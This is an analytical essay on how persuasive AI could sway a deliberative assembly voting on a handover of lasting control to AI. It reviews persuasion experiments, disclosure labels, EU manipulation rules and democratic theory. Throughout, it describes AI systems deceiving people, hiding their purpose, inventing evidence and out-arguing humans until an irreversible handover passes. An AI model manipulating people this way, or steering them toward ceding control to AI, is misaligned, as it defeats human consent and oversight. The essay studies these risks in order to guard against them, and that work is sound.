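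Some of the results do show an advantage for the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. When the AI later corrected its own false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the first conversation. In the experiment with the newest models, the researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory. Debunking greatly reduced the share who said they would post in favour of the theory, while promotion raised it slightly at most. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where a false claim could damage their reputation. Having to defend a view aloud in an assembly might encourage similar care, but a secret ballot would not.

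### Whether persuasive power follows the truth

The three cases suggest that the direction in which AI persuades people depends mostly on its instructions. Models that weren't given a side to argue moved people roughly as deliberation had, but most models that were given one were about as good at moving people away from the truth as towards it.

The uninstructed models are the more hopeful case, because most people consult assistants without asking them to argue for anything. An assembly might be better off with ordinary assistants than with none, provided nobody has secretly told them to take a side. But DeliberationBench shows only a moderate link with deliberation, and it covers subjects such as taxes and energy, where models have plenty of human argument to draw on. Succession is a much newer subject, and the companies that make the assistants have an interest in the outcome.

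The advantages of the truth also depended on somebody knowing it. Quiz takers became wary of Claude because they could recognise some of its wrong answers. The corrections worked because the AI had facts to rebut its earlier claims, and the instruction to be accurate worked because GPT-4o could usually tell which claims were accurate. These protections would be much weaker on a question that nobody can yet answer.

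People might judge more accurately if a second AI exposed the first one's fabrications. This would help least with misleading arguments built from true facts, because the second AI would have to explain what the first had left out rather than show that a claim was false.

### A question without an answer key

Some parts of the succession question can be checked against existing records, such as whether an AI system makes fewer errors than doctors or has passed a particular safety test. Researchers could test whether an assistant leads people to accurate beliefs on these points, as they did with the quiz. Other parts are forecasts, such as whether people could regain control if a handover went badly. The quiz also included forecasts, but researchers learned their outcomes soon afterwards. The outcome of a handover might take decades to become clear, and by then people might no longer be able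 to act on it.

The rest of the question depends on values, which fact-checkers can't score. A deliberative poll is one of the few standards available here, because people can accept the procedure as fair without agreeing in advance on the right result. But someone has to run a poll on the subject before anyone can compare AI's influence with it.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has held several public deliberations on AI. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the Meta Community Forum, where people from several countries discussed chatbots. The 36 chatbot proposals in DeliberationBench came from this forum. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a later forum on AI agents, held with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, which had 503 participants from the United States and India (*Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents*,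 2026). The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. All three deliberations were on narrower questions than whether AI should have lasting control over the future.

Surveys have come closer to that subject. In June 2026, 86 per cent of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A switch that people could always use would rule out a handover, because they could take back control at any time. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.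 The organisation describes the exercise as a structured dialogue rather than a representative poll.

These two answers are compatible, because someone can expect AI to decide better than politicians and still want to be able to switch it off. Researchers could use a deliberative poll to ask the same people both questions, then ask again after they had heard the strongest arguments about permanence. The voter survey recorded only what people thought without hearing those arguments, so it can't show whether an AI that talked them out of wanting an off switch would be misleading or informing them.

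A deliberative poll on a handover could serve as a benchmark only if AI had not already shaped it. If an assistant had written the briefing material, or participants had consulted it each evening, a later match between the poll and that assistant would show little more than the assistant's own influence. Organisers would need at least some groups that worked without AI, using material written by human supporters and opponents of a handover. They would also have to repeat the poll often. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their comparison because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and they expect fast-changing topics such as AI to be especially difficult.

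Even a careful poll would not show whether AI assistants had improved people's judgment. Suppose support for a handover fell by 10 points in the groups without AI and rose by 10 in the groups with it. The assistants might have misled people, or they might have raised a good argument that everyone in the other groups had missed. Organisers could give that argument to the groups without AI and see whether it still persuaded people who had time to look for its flaws.

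## Warnings, labels and rules against manipulation

An assembly that lets its members talk to AI systems could at least use warnings or labels to tell them what they are dealing with. These are very easy to add and leave everyone free to listen. Laws and company policies go further by limiting what AI systems may do to the people who use them.

### A warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a few sentences of advice make people harder to persuade. They wrote a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In a specific warning, they also told people which way the model had been instructed to persuade them.

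In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy. In the second, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The model argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle.

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in opinion change (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
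|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 political questions | General | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 political questions | General and specific | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by an estimated 48 per cent, and the general warning alone reduced it by 46 per cent. Naming the direction of the model's argument added little, perhaps because people could tell within a message or two which side the model was arguing for.

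The researchers got the estimate of about half by expressing each reduction as a percentage before pooling them. When they pooled the raw points instead, the warnings removed 2.1 points, while people without a warning had moved by about 8.4, which suggests a reduction nearer a quarter. But because the model mostly argued against people's starting positions, some of those 8.4 points were probably just extreme answers drifting towards the middle. A warning can't remove that drift, so the warnings may have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

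Nobody knows yet whether the warning makes people less willing to accept accurate information. Both experiments used contested political questions, and neither measured whether people rejected true claims. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. But someone could trust AI as much as before and still discount a correct statistic from a model they suspect of having an agenda. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, telling people the AI's aim in advance did not detectably weaken its debunking of conspiracy theories, but the experiment might have missed even a halving of the effect.

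A warning could also tilt a debate between AI and human speakers. If it halved AI's 12.9 points in the UK policy conversations, AI would be left with about 6.5, less than the champion debaters' 8.3. But nobody had warned the listeners about the debaters either, and a similar warning might have made the debaters less persuasive too. An assembly that warned its members only about AI speakers would handicap whichever side relied on AI more.

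### Labels that identify an AI

The European Union relies on a simpler measure. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much such a label protects people. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had already been persuasive on them. The chatbot used the information strategy that had worked best in the 19-model study.

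| What people saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| The EU's "AI-generated" label and a permanent banner | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference. Disclosing the purpose and instructions, including the instruction to hide the goal, halved the effect. The estimated effect was smaller with this disclosure for all 60 policies.

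Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30 per cent of those who were shown no label remembered seeing one.

Labels have also failed when they told people something new, so that can't be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Only 31 per cent of people without a label guessed that an AI had written the message, while 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Yet the AI label changed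 the message's effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). Calling the AI an expert may have offset some suspicion, but the result suggests that people don't discount an argument just because a machine wrote it.

Other studies have found that AI labels make people view messages less favorably. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with such a label. Some of this evidence concerns what people think of a message rather than whether it changes their opinions, and people can accept an argument even if they dislike its source.

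### Why people argue less with an AI

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

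Participants saw little point in arguing with an AI they couldn't persuade. Many thought an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. When another person disagrees with us, we usually defend our view and try to change theirs, which reminds us of our own reasons. If people don't do this with an AI, they hear its case without rehearsing their own.

This finding may be compatible with the EU label making no difference, because nearly everyone in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so any reluctance to argue would have affected all three groups. It is harder to reconcile with Boissin and colleagues' finding that AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether or not people thought it was human. People may defend a theory they believe in against any opponent, but not bother to defend their preferred time for a run against an AI.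 Most members of an assembly on AI succession would probably care more about the subject than about exercise, though many would be new to it.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose seems to counteract this reluctance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the instructions reported arguing against the chatbot half a point more on a seven-point scale. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people who saw no label, so they weren't just leaving early. Organisers could also encourage members to argue back by asking them to write down their best objection to an AI's case before they vote, although no experiment has tested this.

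### Where disclosure falls short

Honest disclosure puts the side that practises it at a disadvantage. People who saw the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Suppose a campaign for a handover hides its chatbot's purpose and gains 12.6 points, while a campaign against it discloses everything and gains 6.3. If the two effects simply added together, the audience would move 6.3 points towards a handover because one side had been less honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also expect disclosures to have less effect as people get used to them.

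An adviser, by contrast, may have no persuasive purpose to disclose. In the voice experiment on feminism, GPT-4o moved people's opinions even when the researchers had given it no position. A truthful notice that an assistant has no instructions to persuade anyone might therefore lead people to relax when they have reason to be careful. The general warning suits an adviser better because it covers selective answers as well as hidden instructions, but Orchinik and Rand tested it only with models that were trying to persuade.

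The AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These marks could help an assembly's staff find submissions that AI had written, but wouldn't show what those submissions left out.

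### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Breaking it can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, list four conditions, and the ban applies only if a case meets all of them:

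1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

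The ban does not require intent, so it could cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques during training even if its developer did not want it to.

An AI that argued openly and truthfully for a handover would almost certainly be legal, because it would not meet the second condition. The European Commission treats influence as lawful persuasion if it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. There is no limit on how persuasive such a system may be or how many people it may talk to. A very one-sided case might be less clearly legal, since the Commission's guidelines cite a consumer-law ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. It isn't clear how far that reasoning extends to political argument.

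A chatbot that hid its purpose or invented a safety record for the systems that would take over could meet the first three conditions, but the fourth would still be difficult to meet. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the purpose of the ban, mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Under the guidelines, wider harm to society may compound these in some cases, but losing the power to govern ourselves fits none of the main categories neatly. Supporters of a handover would also deny that this loss was a harm. A regulator who applied the ban to their campaign would therefore have to decide whether a handover was harmful, which the deliberation was supposed to settle.

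The Commission says that false statements a model makes by accident may not count as deception under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. This allowance is for systems that are neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as elections. A chatbot that makes several false claims in the course of citing a lot of evidence might therefore be less likely to breach the ban in everyday use than in a referendum on a handover to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban has a high threshold and that some of its elements are highly subjective.

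The EU added two prohibitions to its list of banned AI practices on December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), but they cover sexual content made without consent and child abuse material, not persuasion. The EU's rules on political advertising, which don't yet cover chatbots, require ads to name their sponsors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see these rules as a better model for persuasive AI.

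### What the developers promise

Leading developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI used to include persuasion, and its recent models had already reached "medium" risk when it stopped evaluating persuasion specifically, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a risk gets priority only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with persuasion through its published guidance on model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

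In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for further research under the framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Most persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria poorly because opinions shift gradually and can shift back, but persuading people to approve an irreversible handover to AI would be an exception.

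OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which was written to align with Californian and EU requirements and lists harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. The older framework remains the basis for how the company handles the most serious risks.

Google has kept manipulation in its main framework, though it calls its approach exploratory. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Google would release such a model only after judging that its safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind (2026) tests both how well models manipulate people and how readily they attempt it.

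Google's threshold might not apply to a vote on AI succession, even though the stakes would be high. The framework classes manipulation as misuse, in which a hostile person exploits the model. A lawful campaign for a handover isn't obviously hostile, and if an assistant favors one side without anyone having intended it, nobody is exploiting it. For the threshold to apply, someone would also have to decide that a handover was harmful, as with the European ban.

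Of all these rules, OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning come closest to covering open and truthful advocacy, because they depend on what a customer uses the model for, not on whether the model deceives anyone. They would apply to both opponents and supporters of a handover. However, they wouldn't stop a voter from asking ChatGPT what it thinks. OpenAI, which enforces them, has also publicly taken a side in the debate.

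### What each protection leaves alone

An AI system can gain an advantage through the number of claims it makes, framing that people don't notice, deception, or trust it hasn't earned. None of the protections covers all four.

| Protection | Volume | Unnoticed framing | Deception | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claims may carry less weight, but there are as many to check | Mentions selective answers; untested on drafting | Doesn't show which claims are false | Addresses it directly |
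| AI label | Not addressed | Not addressed | Stops an AI from posing as a person | Little or no effect |
| Disclosure of purpose and instructions | Claims carry less weight, but there are as many to check | Reveals only framing that the instructions call for | Reveals a hidden purpose, but not false claims | Reduces trust in advocates; may increase it in advisers |
| European ban | Not addressed | Covered only if manipulative and significantly harmful | Covered if significant harm is likely | Not addressed |
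| Google's manipulation threshold | Not addressed separately | Covered only as severe misuse | Covered only as severe misuse | Not addressed separately |
| OpenAI's usage rules | Restrict campaigns, but not ordinary users | Not addressed in ordinary use | Investigations target influence operations | Not addressed |

Framing is the hardest of the four to guard against. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people that a writing assistant was biased, but the warning did not protect them. Having supporters and opponents each draft the ballot question would probably help more than labeling the assistant.

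The volume of AI argument is easier to control, at least inside an assembly. Limiting AI to human speed and length removed its lead over the coached debaters, and a delay before the vote would give the AI's effects time to fade. Organisers would have to impose both measures themselves, because neither the AI Act nor the companies' frameworks require them.

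## Whether unequal persuasive power makes the deliberation unfair

Organisers who capped an AI's word count or postponed a vote would be restricting speech because it is too persuasive. They would need a good reason, and democratic theorists disagree about whether skill in argument can be unfair.

### An equal chance to speak

The least demanding standard gives everyone an equal chance to speak. It comes from Habermas's ideal of deliberation, which the philosopher David Estlund describes in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006) as a discussion in which everyone affected has an equal say and nobody's prejudice, wealth, power or dishonesty distorts the result. The philosopher Joshua Cohen turned this ideal into a test of legitimacy. Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) quotes Cohen's view that a decision is legitimate if and only if people would agree to it after "a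 free and reasoned consideration of alternatives by equals".

If an equal chance means equal time, AI's advantage is not unfair. In the UK policy experiments, AI and human persuaders had the same access to the same kind of people, but the AI wrote far more. Organisers could instead limit both sides to the same number of words at the same pace. When this was tried, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. Both rules treat the sides equally, but the choice between them could decide the vote.

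In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, the political scientist Justin Pottle (2025) bases the right to take part on people's status as political equals, regardless of how much they know. AI systems don't have that status today, so capping their words doesn't deny equal time to anyone entitled to it, though it does limit members who want to argue through an AI. Anyone who thinks digital minds deserve political rights would disagree.

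Estlund borrows the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn's example of the traditional New England town meeting, which forbids people to talk out of turn or stray far from the topic but leaves everyone free to express any view. A word limit on every speaker, human or AI, would be a rule of this kind.

### Equal influence

Cohen's own principles for deliberative democracy go beyond speaking time to include "equal opportunities for effective influence", a phrase that the philosopher Fabienne Peter examines closely in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*. The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson similarly call for equal opportunity of access to political influence. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that equal resources are not enough if people differ in what they can do with them. A member who is a barrister and one who has never spoken in public may each get ten minutes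 at the microphone, but they don't have the same chance of changing anyone's mind.

Lynn Sanders, a critic of deliberative democracy, found unequal participation in studies of juries. Jurors all have the same right to speak, but women, non-white people and poorer people spoke less than well-off white men, were interrupted more often, and hardly ever became foreman. Sanders warned that deliberation would probably entrench inequality unless the surrounding society was already committed to equality.

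By this standard, AI's advantage is unfair almost by definition. Estlund thinks the standard rules out too much, because a good argument is itself a form of power. A rule that strictly equalised influence would have to cancel the effects of good reasons as well as those of money and status. Pottle explains that many theorists therefore allow unequal influence that comes from better arguments and object only to unequal influence from other sources.

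Some of AI's persuasive advantage may come from the quality of its arguments, because it often has relevant facts that a human speaker lacks. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives reason to doubt that quality explains most of it. The total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which suggests that the AI gained from making more claims, whether or not they were true.

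Equal influence is also hard to put into practice without prejudging the debate, a problem Peter describes as a dilemma. If the rules guarantee only basic resources such as speaking time, some people will be only nominally equal. If the rules guarantee equal influence, somebody has to decide in advance which differences matter and how to correct them, but deliberation should examine contested judgments of this sort. Peter sees reasons to prefer guaranteeing only basic resources. For a debate on succession, organisers would have to decide whether AI systems are participants or equipment, and which side their skill favours. Supporters and opponents of a handover would probably disagree about both.

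Some theorists ask for enough influence rather than equal influence. Human speakers would then need to be able to get their case across, even if an AI could argue its own case better. This standard is easier to meet, but somebody still has to decide how much influence is enough.

Pottle thinks rules for the discussion come too late, because people arrive with concepts from elsewhere. Researchers attribute the fall in American support for the death penalty to the argument that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. That argument doesn't challenge the idea of punishment as retribution, so it doesn't make rehabilitation easier to argue for. An assembly member who has spent a year discussing the future with an AI assistant might similarly arrive thinking of political control as a question of competence, and limiting AI speakers during the sessions wouldn't change that.

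### Good decisions and honest persuasion

Estlund argues that fairness alone can't explain why anyone should respect a democratic decision. The fairest way to choose between two options is to flip a coin, but hardly anyone would accept that on a serious question. Adding discussion doesn't help if only fairness matters, because an assembly could deliberate and then pick at random from the options that still had supporters. Estlund concludes that people value voting partly because they expect it to do better than chance. He therefore requires a legitimate procedure to be fair and also, on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, the best at reaching good decisions.

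A very persuasive AI would be welcome on this standard if it improved people's decisions. Whether it would do so seems to depend mostly on its instructions. Under Estlund's requirement, supporters of a handover could not rely on the claim that their AI argues only for what is true unless reasonable opponents could accept that claim too.

Freedom from manipulation protects the listeners rather than the speakers. An AI could win over an entire assembly and still meet this standard if its reasons were honest, but it would fail if it won even a single vote with an invented statistic. Listeners can't apply the standard themselves, so somebody outside the conversation has to check whether it is met. In the UK policy experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

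A stream of long, instant replies leaves people less time to think of objections, which could make speed manipulative in itself. But the evidence so far doesn't show that a fast, honest AI bypasses people's reasoning. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's persuasive effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the humans' did.

### Equality of arms

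The European Court of Human Rights requires that each party to a case have a reasonable opportunity to present it without a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent, a principle called equality of arms. In 2005 the court applied this principle in favour of Helen Steel and David Morris, two campaigners whom McDonald's had sued for libel over a leaflet. McDonald's had specialist lawyers, while Steel and Morris had no legal aid and largely defended themselves through 313 days in court and about 40,000 pages of documents. The court found this unfair, but it also said that states don't have to give both sides the same resources.

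In court, a party can't complain just because the other side's barrister is better. The gap has to be large enough to stop the weaker side from presenting its case properly, and the volume of material can contribute to that. An AI advocate that makes 37 factual claims in a conversation creates a similar problem for a human opponent who has a few minutes to answer. The usual remedy in court is to help the weaker side rather than silence the stronger one. For an assembly, the equivalent of legal aid would be fact-checkers, research staff and a capable AI for whichever side lacked them.

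An assembly is also more exposed to skilled advocacy than a judge is. A judge has practice in discounting advocacy, has to give reasons for the decision, and usually knows that a higher court can reverse it. Assembly members have none of these protections unless the organisers create them.

### An assembly of 100

Suppose 100 members vote on a handover that needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. At first, 40 support it and 60 oppose it. Each opponent then talks with an advocate of the handover, and everyone votes the same day. In the UK policy experiments, 48 per cent of opponents switched sides after talking with an AI, and 24 to 34 per cent did so after talking with a human, depending on the group. At those rates, the votes in favour would be:

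AI advocate: 40 + 0.48 × 60 = 68.8, or about 69

Human advocate: 40 + 0.24 × 60 = 54.4 up to 40 + 0.34 × 60 = 60.4, or 54 to 60

The handover passes with the AI advocate and fails with any of the human groups, champion debaters included.

These figures assume that no supporter defects, that members vote the way people in the experiments answered a survey, and that results for issues such as immigration and the monarchy apply to a handover. Some people also change their answers when nobody has argued with them, so the advocate may not have caused every conversion.

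The AI's margin is also narrow. It needs to convert 27 of the 60 opponents and converts about 29 on average. If each opponent independently had a 48 per cent chance of switching, the handover would pass about 72 times in 100. At 34 per cent, the best human rate, it would pass about 5 times in 100.

Ten months later, only about a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, and about a twentieth of the humans'. If conversions faded in the same proportion, the AI would keep about four of its 29 converts and a human advocate about one. In a vote held then, the handover would get 44 votes after the AI's persuasion and 41 after a human's. The number of lasting converts could be higher or lower than this, because the follow-up figures describe average shifts on a scale. For example, someone who had only just crossed the middle could cross back after a small change.

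An AI could instead try to persuade the 40 members who support the handover to oppose it. The calculation then assumes that AI is as good at talking people out of a proposal as into one, and that no opponent switches to supporting the handover.

| Who speaks | Votes for the handover that day | Votes ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 |
| Human advocate | 54 to 60 | 41 |
| AI advocate | 69 | 44 |
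| Human opponent | 26 to 30 | 39 to 40 |
| AI opponent | 21 | 37 |

Under a two-thirds rule, blocking a proposal is much easier than passing one, so AI's extra skill matters more for passing the handover than for blocking it. Even if 80 members supported the handover at first, an AI opponent that spoke to all of them would reduce its support to about 42 votes, and a human opponent would reduce it to between 53 and 61. The proposal would fail in both cases because it needs 67 votes. An AI advocate could reach 67 from about 37 initial supporters, while human advocates would need to start with 50 to 57.

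The example measures the size of AI's advantage and is not meant as a proper procedure, since an assembly that heard only one side would be unfair whoever spoke. It also shows why Estlund's standard is the hardest to meet. If the AI argued equally well for a good handover and a disastrous one, either would pass about 72 times in 100, so the result would be some evidence of which side had the AI but almost no evidence of whether the handover was wise.

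### Gifted speakers and expert advisers

Human advocates also differ in persuasive power, and nobody proposes to ban champion debaters from public life. But that existing inequality may also be unfair, as Sanders argued. AI also works on a different scale. A champion would need 14 hours to give each of the 60 opponents 14 minutes, while an AI could hold all 60 conversations at once.

Talented people are also found on every side of most arguments, whereas a few companies supply the strongest AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that these companies could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for. They could do this even if every campaigner had equal access to the models.

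Expert advisers are a closer precedent, because societies already depend on people who know far more than those they advise. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, explains why this need not threaten self-government. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. He calls the assumption that expertise alone confers authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can accept persuasive experts as long as they remain free to ignore or replace them. A handover to AI would end that freedom, so the precedent supports taking AI's advice much more than giving it control.

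### If the better case wins

A persuader's success is weak evidence for a case that someone else assigned to it. The AI in the UK policy experiments out-persuaded humans on whichever policy it was given. This weakens the argument that the side that argues better deserves to win, although an AI that won by the honest persuasion Binder describes would have helped its listeners.

Binder also believes that entirely rational persuasion can be dangerous. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Senators got seats they preferred, and Johnson gained influence even over those who disliked him. An AI could arrange such bargains among far more people. Each person might benefit from their bargain and still wish the AI had less power, but anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the AI down. One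 purpose of an assembly is to let people judge the overall result of such bargains together, which they can't do by accepting or refusing them one at a time.

### If both sides have AI

Opponents of a handover can use AI as well. Suppose an AI advocate talks to the 60 opponents and an equally good AI opponent talks to the 40 supporters, each with a 48 per cent conversion rate. The handover then gets

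0.52 × 40 + 0.48 × 60 = 49.6 votes

so it fails, as it would have done with no advocates at all. But an assembly that began with 90 supporters would also finish near the middle (0.52 × 90 + 0.48 × 10 = 51.6). When nearly half of each side changes its mind, the starting opinions hardly matter. In reality the conversion rate would surely not stay the same in such a one-sided assembly, and members who heard both cases could compare them. Still, the arithmetic suggests that equal persuaders aren't enough for a good decision. Two very strong ones could bring the vote close to the coin flip that Estlund rejects, which treats both sides fairly and ignores the merits.

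Equality between the sides would also be hard to keep. Models may argue one side better than the other, and the richer campaign may have a better model. Binder suspects that competition among AIs would not stay even, because a small advantage brings in money and influence that can be used to gain a bigger one.

Even a perfect balance of power would fall short of Habermas's ideal. Estlund compares it to two people pointing guns at each other. Each has reduced the other's power to dictate terms, but their conversation is not ideal. The balance may still be worth having. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a Crooked Timber blog post, quotes Cohen's view that parties may need a rough balance of power before they will listen to reason. Cohen doesn't count this against deliberation, because he distinguishes an activity from the conditions that make it possible.

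Estlund's advice depends on the setting. In public argument, where nobody can enforce good behaviour, he would let the disadvantaged side use sharper methods to restore some balance. In formal bodies such as legislatures, he would keep strict rules, because these bodies can come closer to the ideal and people can say what they like elsewhere. If this advice were applied to a handover, opponents could match a campaign's AI with their own in the public debate, while the assembly would limit AI on both sides.

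### Refusing to be moved

Some people might refuse to argue with AI at all. In *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, Fung quotes the philosopher Iris Marion Young's description of an activist who chooses protest and criticism over deliberation, believing that even discussions that seem to follow the rules usually favour the powerful. *Deliberative Democracy and the Problem of Power*, a reply to Young and Sanders, accepts that deliberative democrats must confront such warnings and draws on practical experience to answer them.

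Some opponents of succession go further than the activist and claim a right to protect their own place in the world even if somebody has "proved" that another arrangement would be better. Their critics reply that the founders of AI companies could use the same right to ignore every argument for keeping humans in control.

A refusal to be moved by any argument one can't answer would block true arguments along with false ones. A more careful rule depends on how easily the speaker could have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion. In terms of probability,

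odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of hearing such a case if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of hearing one if it is false)

Suppose a member thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a handover would be good, which is odds of 1 to 3. A human speaker then makes a case for the handover that the member can't answer. If human speakers can make such a case for 60 per cent of true conclusions and 20 per cent of false ones, the member's odds should triple to 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. If an AI can do so for 95 per cent of true conclusions and 90 per cent of false ones, a case from the AI that the member can't answer should raise the estimate only to 26 per cent.

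The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how someone can lose an argument to an AI and still be right to barely change their mind. By the same reasoning, anything that makes an AI worse at arguing for false conclusions makes its arguments more informative. An instruction to use only accurate arguments had that effect on GPT-4o in the experiments on conspiracy theories. A member who knows that an AI is under such a restriction, and that someone has tested the restriction, should give its arguments more weight. The restriction helps much less with moral questions, where nobody can certify which arguments are accurate.

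### A decision that nobody can take back

Estlund thinks people can accept a democracy's bad laws as legitimate because the procedure that produced them is fair and does better than chance. In ordinary politics the losers can also find a better speaker, wait for the effects of a clever campaign to fade, and try again. A handover to AI would take away these chances to recover. An unfair gap in persuasive skill that is tolerable in a vote on parking charges could therefore be intolerable in a decision about AI succession.

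Delay also has downsides. Suppose each year without a handover loses 1 unit of value because AI would have run things better, and a mistaken handover loses 100. Another year of deliberation is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistaken approval by more than one percentage point (0.01 × 100 = 1). But the extra year might raise that chance if it only gave a persuasive AI more time to argue.

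Supporters of a handover could answer that refusing one may also be irreversible. Humans who stay in charge might start a catastrophic war or fix bad values in place for centuries. If that risk is large, both choices could cause a permanent loss, and irreversibility alone is no reason to wait. The disagreement then depends on how dangerous human control is. A skilled AI advocate would have plenty to say about this, and its claims would be very hard to check.

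One safeguard would be to require two votes, ten months apart. In the example, the handover gets 69 votes the first time and 44 the second, so it fails. This rule could sometimes defeat a good proposal, because people forget sound reasons as well as unsound ones. Members could reduce that danger by rereading both cases before the second vote. But if they also talked with the AI again, much of the original effect would probably return, and the second vote would test little more than the first.

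### Whether persuasion produces consent

A handover to AI is supposed to happen by consent. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that self-rule requires a procedure that secures the voluntary consent of those who must comply with the decision. It isn't obvious that 69 votes won by a far better arguer would amount to voluntary consent.

Losing an argument does not by itself invalidate consent. Patients agree to operations after talking to surgeons whose advice they could never rebut. Their consent counts because the surgeon has to be honest about the risks, and because they can ask another doctor or change their minds before the operation. If the surgeon lies about the death rate, their consent is invalid. Likewise, an assembly that approved a handover because an AI had invented a safety record would not have consented to the handover it was going to get.

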